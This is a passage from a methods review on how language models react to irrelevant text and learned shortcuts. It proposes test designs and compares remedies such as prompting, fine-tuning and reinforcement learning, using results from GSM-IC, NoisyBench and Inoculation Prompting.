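A tester can separate a learned shortcut from general sensitivity to distractors by varying both the training data and the distractor. The tester trains one model on data in which a cue goes with a label, and another on the same data without the cue. Both models then answer the same questions, once with a distractor that contains the cue and once with a neutral distractor of the same length in the same position.

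The outcome should be the shift towards the label that the cue predicts. INS is less useful here because it ignores direction, and a shortcut should push answers in a known direction. With s for this shift, the effect of interest is

(s_cue-trained, cue − s_cue-trained, neutral) − (s_other, cue − s_other, neutral)

where the first part of each label names the model and the second the distractor. The table gives invented shifts, in percentage points, for five possible outcomes:

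| Cue-trained model, cue | Cue-trained model, neutral | Other model, cue | Other model, neutral | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Training taught the shortcut |
| 40 | 2 | 38 | 2 | Both models already reacted to the cue |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Any added text causes the shift |
| 15 | 15 | 2 | 2 | Training made the model sensitive to added text in general |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No sign that either model uses this cue |

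The effect is 37 points in the first row, 2 in the second and 0 in the others. The effect in the second row could come from copying or from a habit learned in pretraining, as with the pronouns. The result in the last row does not rule out other shortcuts.

The test data must break the link between the cue and the label. If dates appear only in the class they were linked to in training, the shortcut gives the right answer and accuracy goes up. In the tests in the table above, Sekhsaria and colleagues avoided this by adding dates to both classes. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reverses the link, so a model that uses the shortcut gets lower accuracy.

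Sekhsaria and colleagues came close to the full design. They trained models on data with the cue in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the affected class and tested them with and without the cue, but they did not include a neutral distractor, such as a random word in place of the date.

The design has other difficulties. If each of the four shifts has an independent standard error of 2 points, the combined effect has a standard error of 4. Each kind of training also needs several runs, because models trained on the same data can make different errors. Outsiders cannot retrain a company's models without a suspected cue. They can still compare opposite cues, as Kumar and colleagues did with "her" and "his", but they cannot tell which part of the training taught the habit.

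### Whether remedies remove the dependence

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it can ignore irrelevant text. In the GSM-IC experiments, which added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, Shi and colleagues told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". They also tried a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence, and a majority vote over 20 sampled answers.

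| Method | Accuracy on all variants | Original problems solved in every variant |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4% | 6% |
| With the instruction | 77.8% | 15% |
| With a distractor in the worked example | 76.8% | 14% |
| With both | 78.1% | 17% |
| With majority voting only | 88.1% | 30% |

Using both the instruction and the example was barely better than using the instruction alone, so their effects overlap. Voting helped more, but it doesn't necessarily make the model less sensitive to irrelevant text. It hides errors that occur in a minority of samples, but a shortcut that decides most samples would still decide the final answer.

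The instruction helped less on a more natural task. On questions about football reports, which contain many facts that a given question does not need, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 68.9%. That task has no version without the extra facts, so the total loss from distraction is unknown. The models tested are also several generations old.

#### Training against noise

Lee and colleagues compared stronger remedies on NoisyBench. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers to questions with distractors. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, and a second version added a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the useful passage while reasoning. The prompting method asked the model to find and use relevant text in a collection of documents, rather than simply telling it to ignore noise.

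These are ordinary means of the 11 benchmark scores with random documents in the prompt:

| Model | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.6 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.2 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.6 | 52.8 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

The combined reward gave the best results for all three models. Fine-tuning made the two Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to forgetting. They report a decline for the DeepSeek model too, but only because one near-zero score again lowered their harmonic mean.

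The largest gain the paper reports with random documents for Qwen3-4B is also too high. The paper gives a harmonic mean of 55.5 with the combined reward, an increase of 55.4%, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in the same row is 44.6, an increase of 25%.

Higher scores on noisy prompts do not prove that a model depends less on the noise. The combined reward also improved performance on clean prompts, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning in general. A better measure is how much each trained model's score drops with distractors, relative to its own score without them. A control model given the same reinforcement learning on clean questions would show how much the noisy examples added.

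The training set also contained the same three kinds of distractor as the benchmark. Lee and colleagues took the two sets of distractors from different sources and checked for overlap, which rules out simple memorisation. But the experiment does not show whether a model trained this way would ignore pseudo-words, long runs of whitespace or a planted date.

The GSM-DC experiments have the same limitation, because every distractor came from the same generator. Yang and colleagues first trained a model on problems with two to seven steps, and its performance dropped sharply on longer ones. They then trained on problems with up to 15 steps and found that including many distractors improved accuracy at all noise levels, even on problems longer than those in training. A search guided by a model that scores partial solutions added up to 6.3 points on the longer problems. But a model trained on generated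 examples may learn their surface patterns. On CLadder, four models that began at 52% to 64% all passed 80% after training on 2,000 generated examples, and surface patterns alone could have produced much of that gain.

*Inoculation Prompting* targets a known shortcut more directly. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience tended to have higher sentiment scores. The prompts used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct included an instruction to give such reviews a higher score. On test data with the link reversed, the model did much better than one trained without the instruction. Perhaps it learned to use the shortcut when given the instruction, and not for reviews in general. If so, the shortcut might return when a prompt contains a similar instruction, which a tester could check.

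#### Testing on unseen distractors

A remedy may teach a model to recognise one style of distractor without reducing its dependence on others. Masking attention heads raises the same question, since most of the tests used distractors related to the task. To find out, a tester can leave one kind of distractor out of training:

1. Choose several kinds that differ in form, such as pseudo-words, random documents, whitespace and sentences that contain a suspected cue.
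2. Train one model on all kinds but one, and a control model on the same questions without distractors.
3. Measure each model's per-question changes with the kind left out, relative to its own clean answers.
4. Repeat with a different kind left out.

If the changes shrink only for the kinds of distractor used in training, the model has probably learned the style of those distractors. If the changes also shrink for the kind left out, and by more than in the control model, the remedy has a broader effect. For a suspected shortcut, the distractor containing the cue should also stop pushing answers towards the label that the cue predicts.

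The test set should include some prompts in which the added text contains the answer. Otherwise, a model that has learned to ignore everything except the question would get a perfect score.
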